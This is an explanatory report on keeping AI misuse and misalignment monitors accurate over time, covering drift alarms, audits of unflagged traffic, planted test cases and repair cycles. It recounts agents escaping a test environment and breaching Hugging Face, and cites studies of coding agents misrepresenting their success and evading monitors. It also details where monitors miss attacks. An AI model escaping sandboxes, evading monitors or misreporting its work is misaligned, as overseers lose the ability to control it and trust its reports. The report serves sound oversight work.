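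A delay of 40 prompts is negligible on a large service, but there would be many false alarms. Depending on the classifier, the alarm went off on 2 to 9.5 percent of the unchanged streams, which were each 500 prompts long. Ten million sessions a day would fill 20,000 such streams, so even the 2 percent rate would produce 400 false alarms a day. An operator would have to run the alarm on a small sample of its traffic or set it to respond only to large changes.

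Mixed traffic can raise the false alarm rate even when nothing is wrong with the classifier. One classifier's rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent when Leong tested it on a more varied set of harmless prompts that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. Resetting the alarm threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6 percent.

Real traffic keeps changing, so an operator would need to recalibrate repeatedly. For long deployments, Leong recommends updating the reference set as traffic changes. This avoids alarms about harmless changes, but a slow decline can then become part of the reference and go undetected. Keeping the launch scores as a second reference would guard against that.

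### Why a change in scores is not a loss of accuracy

Leong cautions that the experiment measured how well the alarm detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The streams started with harmless prompts and then switched to mostly harmful ones. A good classifier should give harmful prompts higher scores, so correct scoring could set off the alarm.

Recall can also fall while the scores stay the same, as it does when a company widens its definition of misuse.

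The larger difficulty is that harmful cases are too rare to affect the curves. In a simulation by Leong with one classifier, about 20 percent of the traffic had to change before the alarm detected the change at least 80 percent of the time. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million daily sessions are harmful. Even if all the attackers switched to a new method overnight, only 0.001 percent of the traffic would change, which is one 20,000th of the share needed in the simulation.

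Leong also simulated CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time. It detected a change in 4 percent of the traffic after about 930 cases, but that share is 4,000 times the share of harmful sessions in this example. CUSUM's false alarm rate on mixed traffic is also unclear, because it was about 7 percent in one run and 100 percent in another, and Leong did not resolve the conflict.

Score alarms can help an operator notice changes in traffic as a whole, such as the arrival of users who write in another language. Running a separate alarm for each language and product makes them more sensitive. If Bengali makes up 1 percent of sessions, a complete change in the Bengali prompts would barely affect the overall scores but would be obvious in the scores for Bengali alone.

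When an alarm goes off, someone still has to label recent cases to find out whether recall has fallen. The absence of an alarm gives the operator almost no information about recall on rare harm.

### Auditing what the monitor let through

An operator can measure misses directly by having a more careful reviewer label a random sample of unflagged traffic, then counting the harmful cases. Because the sample is random, every missed case has the same chance of being in it, and the operator doesn't have to guess in advance what the misses look like.

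When OpenAI described the monitor for its internal coding agents in March 2026, it acknowledged that it could not confidently measure false negatives on real traffic. Its newer system includes this kind of audit, sending a random 5 percent of unflagged activity to Layer 1. According to Diario TI, OpenAI does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment.

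This sample can show what the probes miss, but not what the Layer 1 reviewer misses. Finding those misses would require a second sample of sessions that Layer 1 had cleared, judged by a better reviewer. The second sample would matter most for internal Codex traffic and frontier training runs, which skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1.

Confident measurement is hard because harmful sessions are rare. Suppose the operator of the invented service, which has 10 million sessions a day, 100 of them harmful, audits 5 percent of the unflagged sessions. The number of misses the audit finds will vary by chance around an average. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, gives the probabilities in the last row.

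| | Recall of 95% | Recall of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions missed per day | 5 | 20 |
| Misses the audit finds per day | 0.25 | 1 |
| Misses the audit finds in 14 days | 3.5 | 14 |
| Chance of finding 8 or more in 14 days | about 3% | about 97% |

If the operator sets an alarm at 8 misses found in 14 days of audits, it will usually notice when the share of harmful sessions the monitor catches drops from 95 to 80 percent, and it will rarely raise a false alarm. This requires auditing about 500,000 sessions a day, or 7 million in total. During those two weeks, the weakened monitor misses about 280 harmful sessions, 210 more than it would have missed before.

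The operator can also estimate recall from the audit. Each miss in a 5 percent sample represents about 20 misses overall, so 14 misses in the sample suggest about 280 in total. If the monitor correctly flagged 1,120 sessions in the same two weeks, recall was about 1,120 / 1,400, or 0.80. Sampling error alone means the true value could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.70 to 0.88.

An operator can also use an audit to find out why the number of flags has fallen. In the earlier example, correct flags drop from 95 to 70 a day. Over two weeks, a 5 percent audit would find about 2.6 misses if harmful activity had fallen, and about 21 if the monitor's recall had fallen.

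No audit of this kind covers activity that never reaches the monitor, because the operator draws the sample from what the monitor inspected.

### Rarer harm and imperfect auditors

The fewer misses the audit is likely to find each day, the longer the operator has to wait. If 10 sessions a day are harmful instead of 100, reaching the same expected counts of 3.5 and 14 takes 140 days. The operator could shorten the wait again by auditing half of all unflagged sessions, but that would mean reviewing ten times as many.

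Smaller declines also take longer to detect. Detecting a drop in recall from 95 to 90 percent with about the same reliability would take 84 days, even with 100 harmful sessions a day. Declines are easier to detect when the monitor initially missed very little. With a 5 percent audit, an operator could distinguish the two miss rates from *JailbreaksOverTime*, 0.2 and 5.5 percent, in about 20 days. At the lower rate the audit would find almost no misses, so two in 20 days would be enough to set off the alarm.

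These figures assume a perfect auditor. An auditor that recognizes only half of the misses in its sample doubles the wait in the main example to 28 days. It also makes recall look higher than it is, unless the operator corrects for this weakness.

An audit can't reveal a drop in recall caused by misuse that the auditor also misses. Suppose a new kind of misuse lowers the monitor's recall from 95 to 80 percent, and the auditor can't recognize it either. The audit will keep finding 0.25 misses a day, however long it runs. An operator can reduce this risk by using an auditor built on a different model and by having people label part of the sample without seeing the monitor's or the auditor's verdict.

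An auditor can also wrongly mark harmless sessions as harmful. If it does so for one harmless session in 100,000, it produces five false findings a day, alongside at most one real finding. Detecting the drop to 80 percent from the raw counts alone would then take about 140 days. However, people can check five or six sessions a day and discard the mistakes. If the auditor were wrong once in a thousand sessions, they would have 500 to check each day.

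Cost limits how careful an automated auditor can be. At one cent a session, the audit in the example costs $5,000 a day. The investigators of the July incident spent roughly $300 per transcript, and at that rate the audit would cost $150 million a day.

Common misbehavior is far easier to track. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2 percent of them, and severe cases of agents evading monitors about as often. If 2 percent of sessions are harmful, an audit of 3,500 unflagged sessions would find about 3.5 misses if the monitor's recall is 95 percent and 14 if it is 80 percent. The invented service needed an audit of 7 million sessions to find the same numbers of misses.

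Random audits can give an operator a reasonably current estimate of how well its monitor catches everyday misconduct by coding agents. For something as rare as a serious break-in, though, they may find nothing for years. OpenAI says of its own monitoring that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, and that changes in users and tasks make it harder to compare models over time.

### Looking where misses are likely

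An operator can find misses faster by reviewing sessions that are more likely to contain them. LASER, one of two methods for this described on OpenAI's alignment blog, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating.

The other looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. OpenAI found that these were roughly twice as likely to contain misaligned behavior by the model. This signal doesn't depend on the monitor's score, so it can reveal cases that the monitor rated as harmless. But it only roughly halves the number of sessions that reviewers must read to find each case. It also wouldn't help much with misuse, because people who get the harmful help they asked for have little reason to be annoyed.

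Using the monitor's own scores to choose which sessions to audit can help more. Suppose most misses fall just short of the threshold, so that the highest-scoring 1 percent of unflagged sessions contain 60 percent of the misses. The operator in the example could audit all 100,000 of those sessions and a random 4 percent of the rest, which is about the same amount of work as before. At 80 percent recall, the operator would find about 12 misses a day instead of one, and could detect the decline in little more than a day.

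The random part is still necessary because a new kind of misuse may score close to zero. If recall falls for that reason, the 15 additional misses a day are all among the low-scoring sessions. The audit still finds three misses a day in the highest-scoring 1 percent, as it did when recall was 95 percent, so an operator who looked only there would conclude that nothing had changed. In the random sample of the rest, the number of misses found rises from 0.08 a day to 0.68. The operator can see this increase within a few weeks if it counts the two parts separately, but the increase would be hard to notice in a combined count.

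### Planted test cases

An operator can prepare harmful cases and feed them to the monitor instead of waiting for real misses. The operator knows the labels of these cases and can use as many as it likes. If a team plants 100 cases a week and sounds an alarm at 11 or more misses, a monitor with 95 percent recall on such cases will set off the alarm in about 1 percent of weeks. A monitor whose recall has dropped to 80 percent will set it off in more than 99 percent of weeks.

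Planted cases are good for finding faults inside the system. If the team uses the same cases every week, a large change in the result has to come from the monitor, for instance because someone replaced its model or shortened its token limit. If the cases enter through the same route as real activity, they also reveal a broken connection. But a fixed set can't show that real traffic has become different from the planted cases, so the monitor can keep scoring 95 percent on those cases while its recall on real traffic falls.

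Writing new cases addresses this only if they resemble the harm that will occur. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) examines this problem with a hypothetical AI developer that uses the open model Qwen 3.8 27B as an internal agent. A monitor reads the agent's actions and reasoning after each task and flags suspicious transcripts for people to review. The developer wants to know how likely the monitor is to miss the transcript that contains the agent's first dangerous action. That action hasn't happened yet, so the developer has no real examples to copy and must choose a way to generate attacks. The measured false negative rate varies with that choice.

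A monitor's measured recall depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. Suppose a monitor catches 99 percent of blatant attacks and 60 percent of subtle ones. Its recall is about 95 percent on a test set that is 90 percent blatant, and about 80 percent on one that is evenly split. Either figure would match recall in deployment only if attacks there occurred in the same proportions.

Changing the test attacks can also create false evidence of drift. If the team replaces some old cases with subtler ones, measured recall will fall even though the monitor is as good as before. Running the old and new sets side by side for a while would separate the effect of the harder cases from a real decline in coverage.

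Some test cases can come from a model's own behavior instead of a script. OpenAI gives automated auditors a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves, then tests whether its safeguards would still detect the failures the auditors provoke. These cases are more realistic than invented transcripts, but they include only the kinds of misbehavior the auditors managed to provoke.

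### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

An operator can use a past incident as a real test case for its monitors. OpenAI recorded what its agents did before and during the July attack on Hugging Face, so it could test its strengthened monitors on the same behavior.

In the actual incident, the agents first tried to escape the test environment on July 9, two days before the breach of Hugging Face began, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which cites Reuters. OpenAI's staff did not find clues in internal logs until the weekend of July 18 and 19. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to stop the agents well before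 they reached outside services.

Some of that improvement, perhaps most, comes from having a monitor running at all. The July version might also have raised an alert in time if someone had switched it on. OpenAI could replay the incident through that version too, to see how much its later changes to the monitor contributed.

The replay also can't show how people would have responded to the alert. The breach began on a Saturday, and for a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI would presumably page people only during working hours. If agents escaped late on a Friday, the harm could occur before anyone returned to work, even with 30 hours' warning. Diario TI points out that OpenAI conducted the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

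Even a perfect result on the replay would be weak evidence of the monitors' recall on unknown incidents, because OpenAI strengthened them in response to this attack and knew what it looked like.

The attack was also unusually easy to notice because so many agents took part. If a monitor had only a 1 percent chance of flagging each agent's transcript, independently of the others, it would have a 99.9 percent chance of flagging at least one of 700. Far fewer agents had probably escaped when the replayed alert came, so the monitors must have done better than 1 percent per transcript. But when an agent misbehaves alone, a monitor has only one transcript to flag.

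Finally, catching one incident is weak evidence that a monitor works. A monitor that catches only one incident in 20 has a 5 percent chance of passing a test with a single incident. To show with 95 percent confidence that recall is at least 95 percent, a monitor would have to catch all of 59 independent, representative incidents, and no company has a collection like that.

The live alert in September doesn't solve this problem either. OpenAI couldn't have prepared for that escape, but the company knows about it because the monitors caught it. A monitor's recall will always be perfect when measured only on incidents it caught, so an operator also needs incidents that were discovered in some other way.

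Replaying past incidents is more informative when the monitor fails than when it passes. If the monitor no longer flags a known attack, something has gone wrong, and the operator knows exactly which transcripts to examine. It is therefore worth replaying past incidents after every change to the monitor, even though passing proves little.

### What companies could publish

Outsiders have even less information than operators. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, examines what AI companies disclose about monitors that review their internal agents after the fact. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything on this, and it concludes that neither has released enough for outsiders to judge how well its monitoring works overall.

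Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are planted transcripts of harmful actions, but not how many of those transcripts get past the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI objects that this reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. Suppose 40 of 100 harmful cases are obvious and 60 are subtle, and employees report ten of the obvious ones. A monitor that catches all the obvious cases and half of the subtle ones would flag all ten reported cases, but its recall would be 70 percent.

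GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Report what fraction of synthetic attacks the monitoring system sends to human reviewers.
3. Report what fraction of those attacks the reviewers then escalate.
4. Report how much time passes between an attack and its detection.
5. Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they are meant to represent, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

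The second and third figures matter because automated filters discard almost all flagged transcripts before a person sees them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites one developer whose monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reach human reviewers. If the first monitor flags 95 percent of planted attacks, later filters keep 80 percent of those, and reviewers escalate 90 percent of what they receive, then only 68 percent of the attacks lead to a response, but a company that published only the first figure would report 95 percent.

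*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* argues for measuring the whole process, including gaps in the monitor's coverage and mistakes by human reviewers. Testing the reviewers fairly is difficult when they see few cases. If a team that normally handles 50 cases a week also received 20 planted attacks, more than a quarter of its cases would be tests. The reviewers might then look harder than usual, or assume that the next alarming case is another test.

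OpenAI has published the share of its internal coding traffic that it monitored in March, which is relevant to the first recommendation. For the fourth, it has published how long its monitors took to raise an alert in one replay and one live incident. Its October post contains no detection rates, so it doesn't help with the second and third.

Even all five together would leave out misses in real traffic, because the detection rates GovAI asks for come from synthetic attacks. A company that audits unflagged traffic could also publish how many sessions it sampled, how many misses it found and who or what judged them. To tell whether a monitor was getting worse, outsiders would need these figures at regular intervals, with notes on any change to the test cases or the auditor.

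## What does continuous re-validation of a monitor require?

Noticing that a monitor has got worse helps only if someone repairs it and then confirms that the repair worked. An operator can organize this work as a cycle that repeats the launch test on current traffic:

1. List every source of traffic and confirm that each one reaches the monitor.
2. Set a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate for each language and product.
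3. Collect and label recent cases.
4. Test the monitor on cases that played no part in building or repairing it.
5. Apply an acceptance rule that the team wrote before it saw the results, and repair the monitor if it fails.
6. Release the repaired version in stages, and keep the old one ready in case something goes wrong.

### From inventory to release

The inventory comes first because no later step can reveal a problem in traffic that nobody connected to the monitor. Doing it for the first time after an incident is disruptive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, after the July attack on Hugging Face, the company stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. OpenAI says the wider security effort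 caused great cost and delays to its research.

Setting a separate floor for each language and product multiplies the number of tests. A company with ten languages and five products has 50 combinations, and testing each on 100 harmful cases takes 5,000 cases. If each combination has a 5 percent chance of failing when nothing is wrong, the chance that at least one of the 50 fails is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 percent. The company should therefore decide in advance how to retest a failure on new cases, or its staff will soon learn to ignore failures.

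Fresh cases can come from audits of unflagged traffic, investigations and planted tests. The team then has to divide them between repairing the monitor and testing it. A random split can give misleading results. With the jailbreak data from Piet and colleagues, for example, it would put copies of the same template on both sides, so the monitor could pass by recognizing attacks it had already learned. Everything from one template, account or operation should therefore stay on one side. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, kept all data from the same prompt on one side when they trained and scored their system for correcting a safety classifier's mistakes. Once engineers have fixed the failures found with a test set, that set has become training material, and the next round of testing needs new cases.

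The new version can first run alongside the old one on the same traffic without affecting users. Reviewers label the cases on which the two versions disagree. If the versions disagree on one case in a thousand, reviewers label only 100 cases from a sample of 100,000. This comparison can't replace the held-out test, because it doesn't reveal harmful cases that both versions miss.

During the staged release, a sharp rise in false alarms is a good reason to return to the old version of the monitor. This is harder if the company replaced the monitored model at the same time, because the old activation probes may not work on the new model. The company then has to bring back the old model as well.

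### Scheduled tests and triggered tests

Some changes come with a date. An operator knows when it replaces a model or launches a product, so it can test the monitor before the change takes effect. Each kind of event calls for a different test:

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| New version of the watched model | The old probes, on labeled prompts run through the new version; all layers, on misbehavior staged with the new version |
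| New model inside the monitor | Old and new monitors on the same saved transcripts, with invalid replies counted separately |
| New product or integration | Whether its traffic arrives; recall on its input lengths and formats |
| New policy | Old cases with new labels, plus cases of whatever the policy newly covers |
| Incident | A replay of the recorded activity, and a search of past unflagged traffic for similar cases |
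| Alarm about changed scores | A labeled sample of recent traffic |

A discovery about a model's abilities can also be a trigger. After OpenAI concluded on August 7 that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Its earlier rule had covered only reinforcement learning and evaluations.

Scheduled tests are meant to catch changes that nobody announces, such as new slang or a slow shift in what people use a product for. A test triggered by a known change usually examines only the part that changed, so passing it is no reason to postpone the next scheduled test.

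### The cost of waiting

Suppose a monitor's miss rate grows by d percentage points a month, and every T months the operator tests the monitor and repairs it fully. Right after a repair, the miss rate is back at its launch level. Right before the next repair, it is dT points higher. Because the growth is steady, the average lies halfway between:

average excess misses = dT/2

The fixed jailbreak detector's miss rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent in nine months, which gives a d of about 0.59 percentage points a month. The last column of the table applies this rate to an invented service with 100 harmful cases a day.

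| Time between repairs | Average excess (points) | Excess just before repair (points) | Extra misses in nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.07 | 0.14 | about 20 |
| One month | 0.3 | 0.6 | about 80 |
| Three months | 0.9 | 1.8 | about 240 |
| Nine months | 2.7 | 5.3 | about 730 |

These figures may be too low, because much of the detector's loss seems to have come early.

The formula also helps an operator choose the interval between repairs. Suppose each cycle costs $10,000, the service has 3,000 harmful cases a month, and each miss does $1,000 of damage. With repairs every T months, the cycles cost $10,000/T a month and the extra misses cost about $8,850 × T. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at a T of about 1.06, so the operator should repair the monitor roughly monthly. If each miss did $100,000 of damage, the best interval would be about three days. The best interval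 is inversely proportional to the square root of the damage per miss, so if each miss does 100 times the damage, the operator should repair the monitor ten times as often.

The simple formula leaves out the time repairs take. If a repaired version goes live L months after the team collected the cases it is based on, it is dL points behind on its first day. The average excess becomes d(T/2 + L). With monthly repairs and a two-month delay, that is about 1.5 points. Weekly repairs would reduce it only to about 1.2, while cutting the delay to two weeks would reduce it to 0.6. An operator with slow repairs should speed them up before testing more often.

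Engineers use the same reasoning for industrial safety equipment that normally sits idle. An emergency shutdown valve can seize without anyone noticing, so engineers operate it at fixed intervals to check that it still closes, a practice called proof testing. Suppose a valve has a 2 percent chance of seizing in any year and is tested annually. If it seizes, it does so on average halfway between tests, so it stays broken for half a year until the next test. The chance that it is broken when an emergency occurs is therefore 0.02 × 1/2, or 1 percent.

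Proof testing also has to allow for faults it can't find. Closing a valve partway shows that it moves but not that it seals, so leaks can go unnoticed until someone takes the valve apart. A monitor's tests also miss some faults. If monthly tests reveal only 80 percent of the new misses, the other 20 percent add about 0.12 points a month. After a year they amount to 1.4 points, several times the 0.3-point average that the formula gives for monthly repair.

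The formula also doesn't limit the damage from a sudden jump in the miss rate. If a new attack method raises the miss rate by 30 points the day after a monthly test, the excess stays near 30 points for the whole month, or 100 times the average in the table. Valves fail suddenly too, but engineers can estimate how often from records of many similar valves. A seized valve also doesn't make emergencies more frequent, whereas attackers who find a weakness in a monitor can use it as often as they like until somebody fixes it, so the harm is greatest when the monitor is at its worst. Testing more often limits how long this lasts, but a triggered test or a second, different monitor has a better chance of ending it early.

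### Retraining on the monitor's own labels

Updating a monitor every week is practical only if people don't have to label every case. Piet and colleagues removed almost all of that work by letting their jailbreak detector label its own training data. They trained it on one month of prompts labeled by humans. Each week after that, the detector labeled the new prompts, and the team treated those labels as correct and trained a new version on all the data collected so far. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the retrained detector missed 0.3 percent of jailbreaks over the next nine months, no more than it missed when retrained weekly on correct labels. Without retraining, it missed about 4 percent.

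The method worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. If last week's version recognizes nearly all of this week's slightly altered attacks, the next version trains on those attacks with mostly correct labels and can detect attacks that have changed a little more. Monthly retraining worked just as well on the last month of data.

It was much less reliable when the first version was weaker:

| Share of jailbreaks missed at a 1% false positive rate | No retraining | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on correct labels |
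|---|---|---|---|
| Llama detector, one month of human labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama detector, one week of human labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama detector, one week of human labels, retraining every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| TinyLlama, one month of human labels, weekly retraining | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Small classifier on a frozen model, one month of human labels, weekly retraining | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

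In three of the five rows, the detector did worse after retraining on its own labels than it would have with no retraining. Apart from the first row, these results come from single runs, so differences of a point or less could be chance. In every row but the first, correct labels helped the detector far more than its own labels did. The detector in the last row is the closest in design to an activation probe, and its result suggests that retraining the first layer of a layered system on its own verdicts could make that layer miss more.

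The team also tried to save computing power by retraining only on the half of the data the detector was least certain about. The detector then missed 2.2 percent, slightly more than with no retraining. The uncertain cases are probably the ones it most often mislabels, so training on them alone concentrates its mistakes.

The method fails on entirely new attacks, as the team's test with two machine-generated kinds showed. The retrained detector would label most of these attacks harmless, and the next version would then learn from them as examples of harmless prompts.

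To find such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system that classifies a prompt by its effect on a model. When a prompt produces a harmful response, the system separates the reusable part of the prompt from the specific request and tests the reusable part with ten other harmful requests. If the responses cover at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak. It caught 51 percent of the successful attacks of one machine-generated kind and 79 percent of the other, about five times as many as the retrained detector. In the main dataset, it also caught three quarters of the successful jailbreaks that the retrained detector had missed.

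With a false positive rate of 1 percent, it may not be accurate enough to label training data automatically. The team therefore suggests using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts, who can add confirmed attacks to the detector's training data.

### A correction that failed without an error

Leong tested a way to correct a classifier after a change in traffic without new labels. It uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single verdict with a set of plausible verdicts. The set can contain "harmless," "harmful," both or neither. The method uses labeled cases to calibrate the sets so that they contain the right answer 90 percent of the time. When a set doesn't contain exactly one verdict, the classifier abstains, and an operator could send the case to a person.

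The 90 percent figure holds only while new cases resemble the calibration cases. After an alarm, the correction tries to restore it by giving more weight to the calibration cases most like the new ones. To find them, it trains a simple model to tell calibration cases from new ones by their embeddings.

This step failed for three of the four classifiers. Each embedding contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and there were only 300 calibration cases, so the simple model could find a combination of numbers that perfectly separated those cases from the new traffic. It rated every calibration case as completely unlike the new traffic, and all 300 received the minimum weight. Because the weights were equal, they had almost no effect, and the software reported no error.

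On paraphrased harmful prompts, Llama Guard's sets contained the right answer 17.5 percent of the time without the correction and 19 percent with it. The exception was DeBERTa, a small classifier, which improved from 39.5 to 78.5 percent on the same kind of prompt.

Leong partly fixed this by first compressing each embedding to 32 numbers. On known jailbreaks, Llama Guard's figure then rose from 55.5 to 88.5 percent and ShieldGemma's from 69 to 89.5 percent. With 128 numbers, the correction collapsed again for both. Leong did not test the fix on other kinds of change, or measure how often the classifiers abstained by returning both verdicts. Some of the gain could come from these abstentions, since a set with both verdicts always contains the right one but leaves the decision to someone else.

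The test was also harsher than the method is designed for. All the calibration cases were harmless and all the new cases were harmful, so the correction had no harmful examples to work from. An operator relying on the correction would still have had no warning, unless they checked how many calibration cases had the minimum weight or tested the result on labeled cases.

### Repair with a few hundred labels

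Sandoval and Topcu rely on people or a trusted model for a small number of labels. Their method, Regime-Conditional Verification, leaves the safety classifier unchanged and adds small probes to detect its mistakes. These probes read the classifier's activations, whereas the activation probes in OpenAI's system read the monitored model's. For each case, a probe estimates the probability that the classifier's verdict is wrong under the operator's policy. If that probability exceeds one half, the system reverses the verdict.

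It uses separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a sign of harm in the activations suggests that a "safe" verdict is wrong but an "unsafe" verdict is right. A single probe would have to treat the same sign as evidence of an error in one case and of a correct verdict in the other. Two probes agreed with the policy more often than a single probe did in all 60 paired comparisons.

Before any drift, the method caught between 29 and 81 percent of the harmful items that three classifiers had missed on two datasets. It changed false positive rates by anywhere from a 5.3-point decrease to a 7.0-point increase.

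The same probes also serve as an alarm. The system counts how many verdicts look doubtful, and a lasting rise above the normal rate triggers a repair. Sandoval and Topcu tested this with Llama Guard 3 on a stream of prompts and responses from a public dataset. In each campaign, they injected material from one new category of harm, such as fraud or disinformation, and raised its share steadily from zero to 30 percent over 19,000 items. They ran ten campaigns ten times each, and the alarm went off in all 100 runs.

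At the median alarm, roughly 420 items from the campaign had arrived, and the new material made up 11.5 percent of the stream. Serious misuse on a real service is usually thousands of times rarer than that, so this alarm has the same weakness as other score-based alarms. It also went off on 14 of 90 unchanged streams. A plain Kolmogorov-Smirnov alarm detected all 100 campaigns with no false alarms, though slightly later, at 13.4 percent, so the method's advantage is in the repair.

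After an alarm, the system follows a fixed procedure:

1. It obtains labels for 300 items with the same mix of traffic as when the alarm went off, and updates the probes with them.
2. It tests the updated probes on 300 other labeled items.
3. It accepts the update if recall is at most 5 points below its level before the drift and the false positive rate is at most 5 points above.
4. If the update fails, it adds another 300 labels and tries again, up to four times in all.
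5. If every attempt fails, it hands the problem to engineers, who retrain the classifier itself.

This procedure repaired 79 of the 100 drift episodes, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median episode took 600 labels, including the labels used for the test. When Sandoval and Topcu let the system use all the data they had, it repaired 87 episodes.

An episode counted as "repaired" if the update passed the test, even if recall did not improve. Recall rose in only 44 of the 79 repairs, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, and the median gain was 1.4 points. In many episodes, the old probes were probably still good enough to pass, so the alarm had been triggered by a change in traffic that barely hurt their performance.

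The test set is also too small to apply the pass rule reliably. In one episode, the 300 test items included 47 harmful ones, and the system had to catch at least 36 to pass. An update with a true recall of 70 percent, six points below the minimum, would pass about one time in five. An update that had fully restored the original recall of 81 percent would fail about one time in six. That episode failed even after the system had used 3,720 labels, but the same design passed a later retest on a larger set with 573 harmful items.

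The same episode shows why repairing one part of a monitor requires retesting the whole. Retraining the classifier raised its recall by about 6 points, but also raised its false positive rate from 4.7 to 7.5 percent. The combined system passed on the large test set only after the researchers had fitted new probes to the retrained classifier.

Losses can also accumulate across repairs, because the test result after each accepted repair becomes the standard for the next. A repair can pass while lowering recall by up to 5 points, so four passing repairs could lower it from 81 to 61 percent. A fixed minimum for recall would prevent this.

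After each repair, the system also adds the new campaign to what it treats as normal traffic. Two of the five series of campaigns ended when a new campaign set off no alarm. By then, earlier campaigns made up 43 and 54 percent of the "normal" traffic. The system collects no labels without an alarm, so nobody could tell whether the last campaign did any harm. An operator using this method would still need scheduled tests.

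All of these results come from simulations with English text, single exchanges and one campaign at a time. The labels came from a language model that mostly agreed with human judges. An operator also needs access to the classifier's activations, which it may not have if it rents the classifier from a provider. Probes given only the classifier's confidence score caught 22 percent of Llama Guard's misses on one dataset, compared with 70 percent for probes given its activations.

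### Compute, labels and people

Running the monitor itself takes a lot of compute. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored, which is the computation a model does to produce text. The figure varies a lot between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said the estimate reflects internal research. It may therefore not apply to customer traffic.

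Re-validation adds less compute than that. If a new version takes as much compute to run as the old one, running both on a tenth of the traffic adds about 2 percent to the inference bill. Training a repaired version can take very little compute if the monitor is a small classifier. Sandoval and Topcu retrained theirs in about six minutes on one graphics processor.

Labeling can cost far more. If each case takes ten minutes to judge carefully, labeling the 5,000 harmful cases for 50 combinations of language and product takes 833 hours, or about a month's work for five people, not counting the time spent finding the cases.

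False alarms about drift use up labels too. If an operator ran the alarm from Regime-Conditional Verification on a million cases a day and it went off as often as it did on the unchanged streams, it would raise about eight false alarms a day. At 600 labels each, these would require nearly 5,000 labels a day. Running the alarm on a 2 percent sample would reduce this to about one false alarm a week, but the alarm would take 50 times as long to process the same number of cases.

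The people who respond to a monitor's alerts are the hardest resource to expand. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, a highest-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Each false alarm at this level interrupts three teams and may stop a training run.

False alarms are also the reason OpenAI limited paging for much of its traffic to working hours. If working hours make up 40 of the 168 hours in a week, about three quarters of alerts that arrive at random times have to wait. A repair that raises recall can lower coverage if it also adds false alarms. Suppose a monitor sees 98 percent of harmful activity, and a repair raises its recall from 95 to 96 percent. If the repair also causes so many more false alarms that staff act in time on 80 percent of correct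 flags instead of 90, coverage falls from about 0.84 to 0.75.

An acceptance rule should limit the number of false alarms that reach people, as well as the classifier's false positive rate. In the episode with 47 harmful test items, a tolerance of five percentage points would have let the false positive rate rise from 1.9 to 6.9 percent. On a million harmless cases a day, that is an increase from 19,000 false alarms to 69,000. The largest rise in any accepted repair was actually less than one point.

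## Does assuring the monitor face the same cadence problem as assuring the model?

Monitors and models both face the cadence problem, in which a system changes faster than anyone can renew the evidence that it is safe. A developer may release a new model before outsiders have finished studying the last one, and a service may change again before the team has finished testing and repairing its monitor. Monitoring partly compensates for this problem in models, because even if nobody can fully test a model before release, the company can still watch what it does and step in. But this helps only if the company can keep its evidence about the monitor more current than its evidence about the model.

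Assuring the monitor can probably keep pace with model releases for common misconduct and familiar kinds of misuse. For rare and severe harm, or for behavior that first appears with a new model, assuring the monitor is about as hard as assuring the model and may take longer.

### A review published after 93 days

METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's internal monitoring shows how quickly evidence about a monitor can age. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the exercise ran from July 21 to August 11, 2026, and assessed the system as it existed on or before July 21. The 21-day exercise ended 72 days before the two groups published their summary on October 22.

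Meanwhile, the system changed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring, including to all tool use by its Astra model. AFP reported the start of GPT-6 Astra's release on September 3. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* recounts that the model's planned successor had been pulled by the end of that month.

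| Date in 2026 | Days after the tested state | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | 0 | The exercise begins |
| August 7 | 17 | OpenAI concludes that Astra may have critical cyber capabilities, and then extends monitoring to all its tool use |
| August 11 | 21 | The exercise ends |
| September 3 | 44 | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| September 28 | 69 | News breaks that OpenAI has canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
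| October 22 | 93 | METR and Redwood publish their summary |

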